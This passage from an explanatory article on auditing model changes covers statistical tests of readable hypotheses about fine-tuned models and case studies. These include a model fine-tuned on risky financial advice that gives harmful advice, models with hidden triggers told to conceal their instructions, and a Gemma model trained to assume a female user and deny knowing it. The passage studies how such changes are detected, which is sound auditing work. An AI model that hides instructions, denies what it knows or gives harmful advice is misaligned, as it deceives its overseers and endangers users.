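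The guarantee holds when the p-values are independent or positively related. This is plausible for Pope and colleagues, who test each hypothesis on held-out prompts from its own context. The guarantee applies to the list as a whole, so if an auditor picks the three most surprising hypotheses, more than 5% of those could be false.

Madras and colleagues use a version that works for any relationship between the hypotheses. It replaces p-values with e-values, whose average is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true, like the wealth in the betting test described earlier. One way to convert a p-value is $E = 1/(2\sqrt p)$. In the basic version of the procedure, the auditor accepts the $k$ hypotheses with the largest e-values if each of these e-values is at least $m/(0.05\,k)$. For the five hypotheses above, this threshold is lowest when $k = 5$, where it equals 20. The largest e-value is 9.1,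 so the auditor would accept none of the hypotheses.

This example exaggerates the loss of discoveries, because Madras and colleagues used a more powerful version of the correction and a 10% limit. Adding the correction to existing methods still reduced the number of true discoveries by 36% on average for the same number of queries. Part of the loss arises because the auditor has to fix the maximum number of hypotheses in advance, and unused places still make the threshold stricter for the hypotheses that are tested. Their new method, DISCO, corrects only for the hypotheses it tests. To keep the guarantee, its standard form hides the model's responses from the component that chooses what to test next, and gives that component only a rough measure of the evidence for each hypothesis. DISCO made more true discoveries than the other methods with the same guarantee.

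### Grading a hypothesis

Kempf and colleagues grade hypotheses on 500 held-out prompts. For each prompt, the judge reads both models' responses and picks the one that fits the hypothesis better, or picks neither. The frequency $f$ is the share of prompts on which the judge picks a response. The accuracy $a$ is the share of those picked responses that came from the model named in the hypothesis.

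Earlier work combined these into one score, the share of correct picks minus the share of incorrect ones, which equals $f(2a-1)$. If the judge picks a response only when that response alone has the property, this score equals the hypothesis's validity. In the praise example, if the two models' responses vary independently, exactly one response opens with praise on 15% of prompts. That response comes from the fine-tuned model 77% of the time, so the score is 0.15 × (2 × 0.77 − 1), which is again about 0.08.

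Very different hypotheses can have the same combined score. Kempf and colleagues give the example of one that applies to 10% of prompts and is always right, and another that applies to every prompt and is right 55% of the time. Both score 0.1. The first could describe a behavior that the original model never shows, while the second describes a slight shift in something both models do. The first would also give stronger evidence that the models differ. On 500 prompts, it would be right 50 times out of 50, which has a probability of about $10^{-15}$ if the models are the same. The second would be right 275 times out of 500, with a p-value of about 0.014. An auditor looking for rare harmful behavior should therefore sort hypotheses by accuracy and not discard those with low frequency.

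Pope and colleagues use the AUC of the judge's scores instead. If the judge gave only yes-or-no scores, the AUC would be ½ + V/2, or 0.54 for the praise example. They calculate the AUC on held-out prompts from the context where the hypothesis originated and again on prompts from other contexts. A large gap between the two AUCs means the difference between the models depends on the subject. For example, one hypothesis about how an edited model describes entertainers had an AUC of 0.88 in its own context but only 0.56 elsewhere.

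None of these numbers measures whether a hypothesis is worth knowing. Kempf and colleagues had three language models rate each hypothesis from 1 to 5 for interestingness, assuming it was true. The same models also rated how abstract it was, which depends roughly on how much text a reader would need to check it. A hypothesis can be too specific to be useful, such as "uses '|' more often", or too vague to act on, such as "produces better responses". Kempf and colleagues trust these ratings only for ranking hypotheses.

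### What "validated" means

When a hypothesis passes Pope and colleagues' test, a judge that has read the hypothesis can tell the two models' held-out responses apart better than chance. They explicitly don't claim that every clause of the hypothesis is accurate or that it explains why the models differ.

A hypothesis can pass the test even if part of it is false. Suppose it claims that the fine-tuned model praises users more and cites more sources, but only the first part is true. Praise still raises the scores of the fine-tuned model's responses, so the hypothesis can pass. Hypotheses that bundle several traits are common because each additional trait gives the judge another way to recognize the model, which makes the hypothesis more likely to pass. One of Pope and colleagues' hypotheses combined narrative asides, contradictory claims, step-by-step reasoning, ethical limits and transparency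 in a single sentence.

The 2022 system by Zhong and colleagues avoided bundling by ending each hypothesis at the first comma or period. Pope and colleagues instead have a language model sort the validated hypotheses into themes, each listed with its supporting hypotheses. The themes are much easier to read, but the pipeline doesn't test them, which the researchers suggest as future work. Shortening hypotheses may weaken them only slightly. When Pope and colleagues condensed six by hand, the average AUC fell from 0.79 to 0.75. An auditor who needs to rely on a particular clause can test it as a separate hypothesis on new responses.

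The judge may also use cues that the hypothesis doesn't mention. If a hypothesis describes one model as reasoning step by step, the judge might infer that it is a reasoning model and look for other habits of such models. Hiding the source of each response doesn't prevent this. Kempf and colleagues reduce the risk by instructing the judge to consider only the behaviors named in the hypothesis and not to infer the models' identities. They also don't tell the judge which model the hypothesis is meant to describe.

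An auditor can use a no-hypothesis control to check how well the judge separates the models without the hypothesis. The judge scores the same responses with the same instructions, but the hypothesis is removed or replaced with an uninformative one. A hypothesis written for a different pair of models is a good replacement because it has a similar length and tone. If the AUC is 0.74 with the original hypothesis and 0.51 in the control, the judge is relying on the hypothesis to separate the models. If the control gives 0.70, the judge could already separate them, and the test provides little evidence about the hypothesis. A control value far below 0.5 is just as worrying, because the judge can then separate the models and uses the hypothesis only to tell which is which.

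Even a single accurate clause may describe only something that accompanies the real difference. In the 2022 evaluation, "people need shelter" was a typical near miss for texts about earthquakes. Finding the cause of a difference requires other evidence. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a study of how to test explanations of model behavior, discusses a model that sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Comparing responses could easily confirm that description, but it could not establish the cause, which was faulty training data in which the prompts had been translated into English and the responses had not.

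### How far to trust the judge

Judges make mistakes and have biases. Some prefer whichever response comes first, and some favor their own text. Kempf and colleagues swap the order of the two responses at random, which turns a preference for the first position into noise. VibeCheck has each judge read every pair in both orders and counts a tie if the verdict changes. This removes more of the noise but doubles the number of judgments.

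If two models respond identically and the judge doesn't know which model wrote each response, their scores follow the same distribution even if the judge is biased. The bias therefore doesn't raise the false alarm rate, and random errors mainly make real differences harder to detect. The greater danger is a wrong description. If the judge mistakes long answers for honest ones, and fine-tuning made the answers longer, the hypothesis "is more honest" will pass. The models do differ, but an auditor who believes the hypothesis would draw the wrong conclusion about safety.

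Using several judges helps find such errors if the judges don't share the same bias. VibeCheck's two judges agreed only moderately, with an average kappa between 0.42 and 0.51 in most comparisons. Kappa was 0.32 for the use of personal pronouns, which a simple program could count.

Pope and colleagues repeated their experiments with three different judges. All three ranked the changed models in the same order, from most to least different from the original. But for a model with edited facts, an average of 29 hypotheses per prompt set passed with their usual judge, compared with 14 and 17 with the others. The judges also disagreed about which hypotheses were best. Of the hypotheses in the top fifth under either the usual judge or another judge, between 18% and 67% were in the top fifth under both. An auditor can put more trust in a hypothesis that passes with several judges than in its exact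 rank with one.

Comparisons with people are rarer. Pope and colleagues asked two of the researchers and a language model whether each of 60 hypotheses matched a personality that the team had given to one of the models. The two people agreed with each other 77% of the time, and the language model agreed with one of them 83% of the time and with the other 77%. This is encouraging, but it only tested how the language model judges hypotheses, so it doesn't show that the judge in the main test scores responses as a person would.

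An auditor can check some properties without a judge. When Kempf and colleagues compared two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one hypothesis was that the newer version used more tables. They searched the responses for table formatting and found it in 0.7% of the older version's responses and 13.9% of the newer one's. The judge had given the hypothesis a frequency of 11.4%, close to what the counts imply. Flattery and dishonesty have no formatting to search for, so the auditor has to read a sample of the responses and compare the judge's verdicts with their own.

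## What a readable description costs in power

An auditor who insists on a readable description seems to accept a weaker test, because a sentence is only one of countless ways to tell two models' responses apart. The argument has three steps:

1. A description sorts responses into those that fit it and those that don't.
2. No way of sorting responses separates two models better than the best possible classifier.
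3. So no single description separates them better than that classifier.

All three steps are correct, but a test based on a description doesn't necessarily need more responses than one based on a classifier. For a rare behavior, it can need far fewer.

### Why no sentence beats the best classifier

Let $P$ and $Q$ be the distributions of the original and fine-tuned models, with $y$ standing for a response together with its prompt. The total variation distance between them is the largest gap in probability over all sets of responses:

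$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \max_A \big(Q(A) - P(A)\big).$$

For any set $A$, the gap is a sum over the responses in it:

$$Q(A) - P(A) = \sum_{y \in A} \big(Q(y) - P(y)\big).$$

Let $A^*$ contain every response that the fine-tuned model is more likely to write than the original model is. Changing $A$ into $A^*$ removes only terms that are zero or negative and adds only positive ones, so the sum can't fall. Therefore, no set has a larger gap than $A^*$, whose gap is the total variation distance.

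Now suppose a description fits a share $a$ of the original model's responses and a share $b$ of the fine-tuned model's. Used as a classifier, it attributes the responses that fit to the fine-tuned model, so the accuracy formula given earlier applies:

$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac12 b + \tfrac12(1-a) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12(b-a) \le \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{TV}(P,Q).$$

The right-hand side is the accuracy of the best classifier, which attributes exactly the responses in $A^*$ to the fine-tuned model.

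A description can reach this limit. Suppose the fine-tuned model gives harmful advice in 3.4% of its responses, the original never does, and the fine-tuned model otherwise writes exactly like the original. Every harmless response is slightly less likely under $Q$ than under $P$, because harmful responses take up 3.4% of the probability. So $A^*$ is exactly the set of harmful responses, and the readable description "gives harmful advice" is the best classifier, without any loss of power.

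Anyone who has the full responses can work out which of them fit a description, so the best test on full responses is at least as powerful as any test on the yes-or-no labels. The labels also discard information about how strongly each response points to one model. In *Minimax optimal testing by classification*, Gerber, Han and Polyanskiy (2023) proved that, for several broad families of distributions, tests using yes-or-no classifiers are optimal or nearly so in the worst case, ignoring constant factors. This went against their initial intuition that such tests would lose too much power. Reducing each response to a yes or no therefore does not necessarily lose much power, provided the classifier sorts the responses well.

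### The best classifier is unknown

An auditor would need to know $P$ and $Q$ to build the best classifier, and an auditor who knew them wouldn't need a test. In practice, the auditor trains a classifier on a limited number of responses, and that classifier can be much worse than the best one. Sun and colleagues trained a classifier to tell four chat models apart. With only 10 training samples, it was 40.3% accurate, compared with 25% for guessing. Accuracy kept rising until they had about 10,000 samples.

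Rare behaviors are especially hard for a classifier to learn. If it trains on 1,000 responses from each model, about 34 of the 2,000 contain harmful advice. One might recommend a risky loan and another an unsafe dose of medicine, so they may have few words in common. The other 1,966 responses contain many accidental differences that could mislead the classifier.

A language model that proposes descriptions learned the concept of harmful advice before the audit, so it may need only a few examples to suggest the phrase. A judge can then use the phrase to recognize cases that look nothing like those examples. The auditor therefore doesn't have to collect enough responses to learn the concept from them.

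Classifiers can use prior knowledge too. Sun and colleagues built their classifier from existing text-embedding models, and newer embedding models made it more accurate. An auditor could also give a language model two sets of labeled responses and ask it to classify new ones without stating a rule. Descriptions therefore have the greatest advantage over classifiers that have to learn almost everything from the sample.

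### A behavior in 3.4% of responses

The 3.4% figure comes from Kempf and colleagues, whose judge chose the fine-tuned model's answer as the more harmful one on 17 of 500 prompts and never chose the original's. Their model had changed in other ways too, but the sample sizes below are based on the assumptions that this was the only change, that the judge makes no mistakes, and that the responses are independent. They are for 80% power at the 5% significance level, using one-sided tests because we predict in advance which model is more harmful.

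A perfect classifier would be 51.7% accurate. The auditor would need about 5,350 held-out responses in total to show that this accuracy is better than chance, according to the power formula for classifier tests.

The auditor can instead compare the two rates of harmful advice with Fisher's exact test, as in the earlier calculation for responses that open with praise. If the models were the same and the samples were equal in size, each harmful response would be equally likely to come from either model. The p-value for $k$ harmful responses, all from the fine-tuned model, is therefore about $1/2^k$. Four cases give 0.062 and five give 0.030, so the auditor needs at least five. In 200 responses, the fine-tuned model would produce an average of 6.8 harmful ones and have an 81% chance of producing five or more. The test therefore needs about 200 responses per model, or 400 in total.

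Even this number includes the responses needed to check the original model. An auditor who already knew that the original never gives harmful advice would need only 47 responses from the fine-tuned model, because one harmful response would show that the models differ.

The accuracy test needs so many more responses because the binomial distribution treats every guess as a coin flip, including guesses about the 98% of responses that are harmless. Attributing all the harmless responses to the original model gives an accuracy very close to 50% when half the responses come from each model. The figure of 5,350 applies when the number of responses from each model is also left to chance. With exactly equal numbers, about 3,000 would be enough at the same accuracy threshold, and recalculating the threshold reduces this to about 400.

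The saving therefore comes from the choice of test, and a perfect neural classifier could have it too. The auditor would only have to compare how often the classifier attributes each model's responses to the fine-tuned model. Gerber and colleagues use this difference in rates as their accuracy statistic. They show that, for a given error rate, the number of test responses only needs to grow in proportion to

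$$\frac{1}{s}\left(1 + \frac{\tau}{s}\right),$$

where $s$ is the difference between the two rates. The other quantity, $\tau$, is an upper bound on $r(1-r)$ for whichever model's rate $r$ makes this product smaller. It is close to ¼ when the classifier divides the responses about evenly and close to 0 when it flags almost nothing. For a rare behavior, the requirement therefore grows as $1/s$ instead of $1/s^2$. If the fine-tuned model gave harmful advice in 0.34% of responses, Fisher's exact test would need about 2,000 responses per model, while the binomial accuracy test would need about 535,000 in total.

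In the next table, the difference stays at 3.4 percentage points but the behavior becomes more common. The last column doesn't change because the classifier is always 51.7% accurate.

| Original model | Fine-tuned model | Total responses, comparing rates | Total responses, binomial accuracy test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.4% | 400 | 5,350 |
| 1% | 4.4% | 600 | 5,350 |
| 20% | 23.4% | 3,700 | 5,350 |
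| 48.3% | 51.7% | 5,400 | 5,350 |

The advantage disappears when about half of all responses show the behavior. Gerber and colleagues conclude that people who train classifiers for testing should look for one that flags few responses but separates the distributions well, rather than simply maximizing accuracy. A description of a rare behavior is already a classifier of this kind.

Accuracy can be a weak test statistic even when no behavior is rare. Rosenblatt, Benjamini and colleagues simulated studies with 40 samples and 23 measurements per sample in *Better-Than-Chance Classification for Signal Detection* (2016). Tests that compared the groups' averages directly usually had more power than tests of classifier accuracy. One reason is that accuracy on 40 samples can take only a few values, so the test's real false-alarm rate is often below the allowed 5%. Fisher's exact test has the same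 problem with rare behaviors. In the example above, the possible p-values jump from 0.062 to 0.030, so the real false-alarm rate is well below 5%.

### Paying for the search and the judge

The comparison so far gives the auditor the right sentence and a perfect judge for free. Here is what happens to the 3.4% example when the auditor has to search through many hypotheses, rely on an imperfect judge, or both:

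| Hypotheses tested | Judge | Responses per model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Perfect | 200 |
| 100 | Perfect | 400 |
| 1 | Detects 90% of cases, 2% false alarms | Just over 500 |
| 100 | Detects 90% of cases, 2% false alarms | Roughly 1,300 |

With 100 hypotheses, the Bonferroni correction lowers the significance level for each from 5% to 0.05%. The auditor then needs 11 harmful responses instead of 5, which only about doubles the total number of responses required, because each additional harmful response roughly halves the p-value. Testing 10,000 hypotheses would require 18 harmful responses, or about 630 responses per model. Kempf and colleagues' result, with all 17 of the judge's choices pointing the same way, has a p-value of about 8 in a million and would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for 6,500 hypotheses. Controlling the false discovery rate can require fewer responses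 than the Bonferroni correction when several hypotheses are true.

The same responses can be used to test every hypothesis, so adding hypotheses mainly requires more judge calls. It therefore makes sense to propose many specific hypotheses instead of a few vague ones. Correcting for multiple tests requires more additional responses for common behaviors, where each response provides weaker evidence, but the number of responses needed still grows much more slowly than the number of hypotheses.

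Errors by the judge cost more. Let sensitivity be the share of true cases that the judge detects, and specificity the share of other responses that it correctly leaves alone. If the true rate of a behavior is $r$, the judge reports a rate of

$$(1 - \text{specificity}) + J r, \qquad J = \text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1.$$

If the judge is equally accurate on both models, the false-alarm term cancels when the auditor subtracts one rate from the other, which leaves $J$ times the true difference. For a judge with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity, $J$ is 0.88. The true rates of 0% and 3.4% become measured rates of 2.0% and 5.0%, so the difference shrinks from 3.4 points to 3.0.

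The standard normal approximation gives about 465 responses per model for these rates, and Fisher's exact test needs just over 500. Most of the increase comes from false alarms. If the judge missed 10% of cases but never raised a false alarm, about 220 responses per model would be enough. If it caught every case but had a 2% false alarm rate, the auditor would need more than 400. False alarms make the original model appear to give harmful advice too, so the auditor has to distinguish two nonzero rates. Without them, five harmful responses against none would be good evidence of a difference. For rare behaviors, a judge should therefore avoid false alarms, even if it misses some cases.

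An auditor who knows the judge's error rates can estimate the true rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describe the classical Rogan–Gladen correction, which subtracts the false-alarm rate from the reported rate and divides by $J$. Here it brings the reported 5.0% back to 3.4%. But dividing by $J$ enlarges the noise and the difference by the same factor, so the correction doesn't restore any power.

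A comparison has an advantage over an audit of a single model because the auditor doesn't need to know the judge's false-alarm rate to test for a difference. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) study the single-model case, where a developer wants to show that a model's failure rate is below some limit. They estimate the judge's error rates from a small set of human labels and widen the test's margin to allow for errors in those estimates. This controls false certifications but reduces power. In their simulations with 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels, every practical method had less power than a test given the judge's exact error rates. With 100 human-labeled harmless responses, the estimate of a 2% false-alarm rate would have a standard error of 1.4 percentage points, which is large compared with a rare behavior's true rate of 3.4%.

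The cancellation fails if the judge is less accurate on one model than on the other. Suppose neither model gives harmful advice, but fine-tuning makes one model's answers blunter, which raises the judge's false-alarm rate on them from 2% to 5%. The judge then flags 2% of the original model's responses and 5% of the fine-tuned model's, about what it would flag if the false-alarm rate had stayed at 2% and the fine-tuned model gave harmful advice in 3.4% of its responses. Collecting more responses would only make the auditor more confident in the false description.

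Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found large differences of this kind. When Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions, its $J$ was 0.38 for one model's answers and only 0.09 for another's. In that case study, correcting both models' scores with the same error rates could give a confident estimate in the wrong direction. Fiedler recommends measuring $J$ separately for each model and reporting the difference. For a rare behavior, the auditor can also read the responses the judge flagged. Out of 500 responses from the fine-tuned model, the judge would flag about 25 whether or not the description were true. About 15 of those would contain harmful advice if it were true, and none would if it were false.

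### Finding the right sentence

Someone also has to propose the hypothesis, and the responses used for this can't be part of the test. If the auditor has 200 responses per model and sets aside half for the proposer, the power of Fisher's exact test falls from 81% to 25%. It's better to collect another 100 responses from each model, which would give the proposer at least one harmful response 97% of the time, and between three and four on average. The total would be about 600 responses, still far below 5,350. A classifier also needs separate training data, usually much more.

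A proposer that reads fewer responses may never see the behavior. With the 20 pairs per hypothesis that Pope and colleagues typically use, there's a 50% chance that none of the fine-tuned model's responses contain harmful advice. Even if one response is harmful, the proposer may focus more on a difference that appears in all 20 pairs.

Let $\rho$ be the probability that some hypothesis on the list names the behavior correctly. The probability of finding and confirming the behavior is then

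$$\rho \times (\text{power of the test when the right hypothesis is on the list}).$$

If $\rho$ is 50%, no number of test responses can raise the overall probability above 50%. This limit comes from requiring a readable description. A classifier can also fail to learn the difference, but nobody has to name the difference first.

Estimates of $\rho$ vary a lot with the task. Zhong and colleagues built 300 artificial problems in which two collections of text differed in one way that was relevant to the user's goal and in a more obvious way that wasn't. Their best system, which used the original GPT-4, put the right difference first in 27% of cases. Current models are much more capable, so this figure is mostly of historical interest. When Pope and colleagues gave a model a known personality, 65% of the hypotheses written from prompts on other subjects named it, and at least one did so in every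 run. But a personality can affect almost every response, so it is easier to find than harmful advice that appears in 3.4% of them.

The auditor can raise $\rho$ by proposing more hypotheses. If each proposal had an independent 5% chance of naming the behavior, 100 proposals would include it 99% of the time, and the number of test responses needed would only double. The gain is smaller in practice because proposers tend to repeat the same obvious differences.

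### Diffuse and rare differences

A readable description has less power than a classifier when the difference between two models consists of many weak cues that have no common name. Suppose there are 1,000 independent habits of wording, each appearing in 50% of the original model's responses and 52% of the fine-tuned model's. A test based on a description of one habit would need about 7,700 responses per model, even with a perfect judge and no search.

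A classifier can add up all the habits. A formula that Ramdas and his coauthors use for the accuracy of Fisher's linear discriminant applies approximately here. With 500 training responses per model, the classifier would be about 63% accurate, and a test of that accuracy would need fewer than 90 held-out responses. That is about 1,100 responses in total, compared with 15,400 for the single sentence. With unlimited training data, the classifier would be 74% accurate. To match that, a description would have to name a property 47 percentage points more common in one model's responses than in the other's.

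Testing a list of sentences gives more power than testing one. If the auditor tested 100 sentences, each correctly naming a different habit, about 1,640 responses per model would give an 80% chance that at least one sentence was significant after Bonferroni correction. That is still about three times as many responses as the classifier needs. The calculation also assumes that someone could name 100 habits that are barely visible in any single response. Even then, the one or two confirmed sentences would describe very little of the change.

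Sun and colleagues' results suggest that real differences between models can be diffuse. Their classifier distinguished pairs of Qwen2.5 models of different sizes with 63% to 86% accuracy. To do as well, a single description would have to fit one model's responses 26 to 71 percentage points more often than the other's, and most individual habits probably differ by much less between two sizes of the same model. But a classifier doesn't detect every diffuse difference. When Sun and colleagues changed only the sampling method for one Llama model, their classifier was 50% to 60% accurate.

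A readable description loses the most power when the cues share no idea that a person would recognize, for example when fine-tuning slightly changes the frequencies of hundreds of ordinary words. If all 1,000 habits were instead signs of formality, a judge could combine them as a classifier does, using the description "is more formal".

A test based on a readable description has more power than one based on a classifier when the models differ in one rare behavior that someone can name, provided that a proposer detects the behavior and a judge recognizes it with few false alarms. The advantage is smaller when the classifier starts with good prior knowledge and is paired with a statistical test suited to rare events.

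*Global testing under sparse alternatives* (Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan, 2010) studies a similar choice in a simpler setting, a linear model in which most of the possible effects may be zero. With 10,000 possible effects, a test that pools all of them is close to optimal if more than roughly 100 are real. If roughly 10 or fewer are real, it's best to test each one separately and correct for the number of tests. Between these numbers, both methods are suboptimal and can have almost no power. A classifier or kernel test is somewhat like the pooled test, and a list of hypotheses is like the separate tests, although the exact boundaries don't carry over to language models.

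For the range in between, Arias-Castro and colleagues recommend a method based on higher criticism, which checks whether a list of tests has produced more small p-values than chance would explain. If an auditor tests 100 hypotheses and all are false, about 5 should have p-values below 0.05. Finding 12 would be 3.2 standard deviations above that if the tests are independent. The full method tries many cutoffs besides 0.05. *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* shows that, for a large set of normally distributed measurements with a few real effects, the method succeeds wherever the best possible test does, even if the auditor doesn't know how many effects there are or how large they are.

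An auditor could use this when several plausible descriptions each fall just short of significance. The result would be evidence that the models differ in some of the ways listed, but wouldn't show which descriptions are true. Hypotheses tested on the same responses are usually related, so the auditor should get the p-value by shuffling the model labels and repeating the whole calculation.

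## What descriptions have recovered from changed models

Researchers have tried these methods on models they changed deliberately and on models whose changes nobody has fully listed, such as ordinary fine-tunes and new commercial releases. They can count how often a method detects a change they made themselves. In the other models, a method can still be useful if it finds differences its users didn't know about, but nobody can count how many it missed.

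### Personas added by prompt

Pope and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite a persona, such as a Buddhist or a narcissist, by adding an instruction to the prompt, and compared it with the same model without the instruction. They did this four times for each of 36 personas. The prompts asked the model whether it would say statements from Anthropic's Persona dataset, each of which expresses a particular trait. The prompts covered all 36 traits, so for any one persona, 35 of the traits were about something else.

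One prompt, for example, contained a statement that same-gender attraction is natural, with no mention of religion. The unmodified model cited current scientific understanding. With a Hindu persona, the model cited the Vedas and dharma, and the proposer wrote that it answers through "a Hindu-dharma lens".

At least one hypothesis from these other contexts named the persona in every run, and on average 65% did. The first result could occur even if each context rarely produced the right hypothesis. If each had only a 10% chance, at least one of 35 independent contexts would produce it 97% of the time. The auditor would then have three or four correct hypotheses in a list of 35, with nothing to mark them as correct.

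Statistical validation doesn't solve that problem. An average of 34.6 of the 35 hypotheses passed the test, so about a third of the validated hypotheses did not name the persona. These usually described a related but vaguer trait. Hypotheses that named the persona had an average AUC of 0.96 in their own context and 0.92 in others, compared with 0.90 and 0.82 for the rest. A higher AUC is some evidence that a description is close to the real change, but a description with an AUC of 0.90 can still fail to identify it.

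Some personas were much easier to recover than others. The table also shows how often each trait's prompts revealed the other personas.

| Persona | Other contexts that recovered it | Other personas its prompts revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Wants to influence the world | 88% | 59% |
| Confucian | 87% | 62% |
| Wants a large following | 66% | 95% |
| Politically conservative | 61% | 41% |
| Supports gun rights | 46% | 80% |
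| Opposes immigration | 38% | 81% |
| Opposes LGBTQ rights | 10% | 87% |

Pope and colleagues attribute the lowest figures to the model's apparent tendency to avoid playing someone who opposes LGBTQ rights or immigration. If that is the cause, there was little change to find. Other personas, such as the supporter of gun rights, appeared mainly when the prompt touched on a related subject. More varied prompts would help reveal these personas, but not one that the model hardly expresses. Prompts about LGBTQ rights were still among the best for revealing other personas, perhaps because people with different outlooks answer them so differently.

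This was a fairly easy test because the personas came from the same dataset as the prompts and every prompt asked for an opinion. Recovery would probably be lower if the prompts asked for code or recipes.

### A model trained on risky financial advice

Kempf and colleagues studied a change that appears in far fewer responses. They compared a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with a version fine-tuned on risky financial advice, which can make a model misaligned on other subjects too. The prompts were ordinary requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The table shows some of the hypotheses that two methods produced about the fine-tuned model. One method has a language model compare the responses directly, and the other starts from the features of a sparse autoencoder.

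| Method | Hypothesis about the fine-tuned model | Accuracy | Frequency | Interestingness (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 100% | 3.4% | 2.67 |
| Language model | Gives much shorter answers | 94.2% | 82.6% | 1.67 |
| Language model | Invents facts or details | 71.3% | 39.1% | 3.33 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Gives potentially harmful advice, often as a simple or overconfident solution | 96.5% | 17.2% | 4.33 |
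| Sparse autoencoder | Promotes aggressive or rapid growth strategies, and refers back with more pronouns | 82.4% | 3.4% | 3.67 |

Both methods found the harmful advice. The sparse autoencoder's description applied to five times as many prompts, probably because it also covers advice that is too simple or goes against common practice. The other method's plainer description is easier for an auditor to act on, because every response that fits it is a cause for concern. But the three language models that rated interestingness gave the plainer description a lower score than the claim about invented facts. An auditor who read the list in order of frequency or interestingness could easily have overlooked the most serious finding.

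The hypothesis about growth strategies comes closest to naming the subject of the training data, but the evidence for it is much weaker. Like the plain hypothesis about harmful advice, it applied to 17 of the 500 held-out prompts, but it identified the correct model on only 14. Guessing would do at least that well about 0.6% of the time. This method generated 40 hypotheses, so the hypothesis would fail a Bonferroni correction, which would require a p-value below about 0.13%.

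The average response length fell from 496 tokens to 68, and only the method based on a language model detected the change, though an auditor could have found it by counting words. A classifier could also identify the fine-tuned model on most prompts from length alone, without using the harmful advice.

### Agents that write their own prompts

Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether its diffing agents could discover what a changed model does and when. The team wrote instructions that each had a trigger and a behavior, such as never using the letter "e" when the prompt contains quotation marks. A language model checked each prompt for the trigger and added the instruction only if it was present, so that the instruction wouldn't affect responses to other prompts. The team also instructed the changed model not to reveal its instructions, since an agent could otherwise just ask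 for them.

The team combined seven triggers with three behaviors: replying in French, avoiding the letter "e", and using British English. A report earned half a point for the exact trigger and half for the exact behavior, and a narrower version of either earned a quarter point. In one case, the model replied in French to prompts of fewer than 30 words. An agent reported that the model replied in French to English prompts under about 175 characters and in English to those above about 180. This earned full marks because the agent had found the boundary almost exactly, although it measured length in characters rather than words.

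The agents were generally better at finding behaviors than triggers. One French reply to an English question is enough to suggest the behavior. To find the trigger, an agent has to vary the prompt and rule out everything else the successful prompts share, in only ten turns. The team warns that its choice of triggers and behaviors might explain this result.

Rare triggers were also hard to find. None of the 50 seed prompts contained a spelling error, so an agent could discover the spelling-error trigger only by happening to make one. One agent missed it and reported instead that the two models answered "Are you Gemini?" differently.

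The team also tested whether comparing two models works better than auditing the changed model alone. French replies were too conspicuous for this test, so the team used three subtler changes: reversing the model's usual way of writing formulas, making responses about 10% longer, and switching the indentation of Python code between two and four spaces. Agents that could compare both models almost always scored higher. In one test, the indentation changed only when the prompt mentioned an animal. An agent with both models reported the different indentation but not the trigger, while an agent with only the changed model instead reported that the model tended to name every dog and cat in its stories "Barnaby".

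An auditor who sees only the changed model may report a quirk that the original model shares. The report may be accurate, but the quirk has nothing to do with the change. The auditor also can't recognize a normal behavior, such as two-space indentation, as new without seeing what the original model does. Comparing the two models filters out the quirks they share and makes ordinary behavior stand out if only one model shows it.

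The agents' low false-alarm rate on identical models still matters when 50 agents examine each pair, because a 5% rate, for example, would produce two or three false reports per comparison.

### A trained assumption that every method missed

The clearest failure involves a model that assumes its user is a woman. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B on 500 personal questions whose answers suited a female user but never stated the user's gender. They also trained the model to deny knowing this when asked. They mixed in at least ten times as much unrelated chat data to make the change less noticeable inside the model.

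Kempf and colleagues compared this model with the original using both of their methods, and Google DeepMind's team did so with its agents. None of them found the assumption. They did find other differences, and these were mostly about quality:

- The fine-tuned model gave shorter answers, with 97.3% accuracy and 83.0% frequency.
- It repeated itself more, with 94.1% accuracy and 13.6% frequency.
- It stated more false or invented information, with 72.0% accuracy and 26.5% frequency.
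- According to the agents, it stopped identifying itself as an AI when users asked about safety-critical matters, and it gave answers to logic puzzles without showing its work.

Google DeepMind's team argues that the problem lies in the model organism rather than the agents. Several of the differences the agents reported seemed true when the team spot-checked them. The team suspects that many model organisms are slightly damaged in similar ways, so their intended behavior is only one of many changes and not the most noticeable. By this argument, a method that reports the damage is correctly describing how the model changed.

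There is independent evidence that the label on a model organism can be misleading. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 models from the AuditBench collection before using them. To pass, a model had to show its documented behavior on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it. The researchers also had to be confident that its rate was more than 20 percentage points above the original model's. Only seven passed. A method that "misses" the behavior of one of the other six may have had little to find. (These models could still show the behavior on other prompts or at a lower rate.)

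But the Gemma model did learn to assume that its user is female. Cywiński and colleagues asked it two-choice questions whose right answer depended on the user's gender. The original model did about as well as guessing. The fine-tuned model, without being told the gender, did about as well as the original did when told. Kempf and colleagues confirmed that the fine-tuned model assumes a female user when asked what to wear to a wedding.

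But ordinary requests rarely reveal this. Kempf and colleagues had a language model rate their 1,000 prompts for how likely they were to reveal an assumption about gender, and only 57 scored at least 4 out of 5. They drew 200 new responses from each model on these prompts. Judges found that fewer than 7% of either model's responses assumed a female user, with no significant difference between the two models. A second check, on 513 prompts selected from nearly 20,000, gave the same result. The judging was also unreliable. One judge said a packing list for Morocco assumed a female reader because the list recommended modest clothing "especially for women", but called another list with the same phrase neutral.

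This explains why a comparison on a fixed prompt set failed. It explains the agents' failure less well, because they could have asked about wedding clothes themselves, and one of their seed prompts asked for a joke about the user's outfit. The agents more likely failed because each one stops once it has validated one difference. The fine-tuned model's answers are so much shorter and plainer than the original's that 50 agents can spend most of their reports on that. It might help to tell later agents which differences earlier ones had found, as Pope and colleagues do with their proposer.

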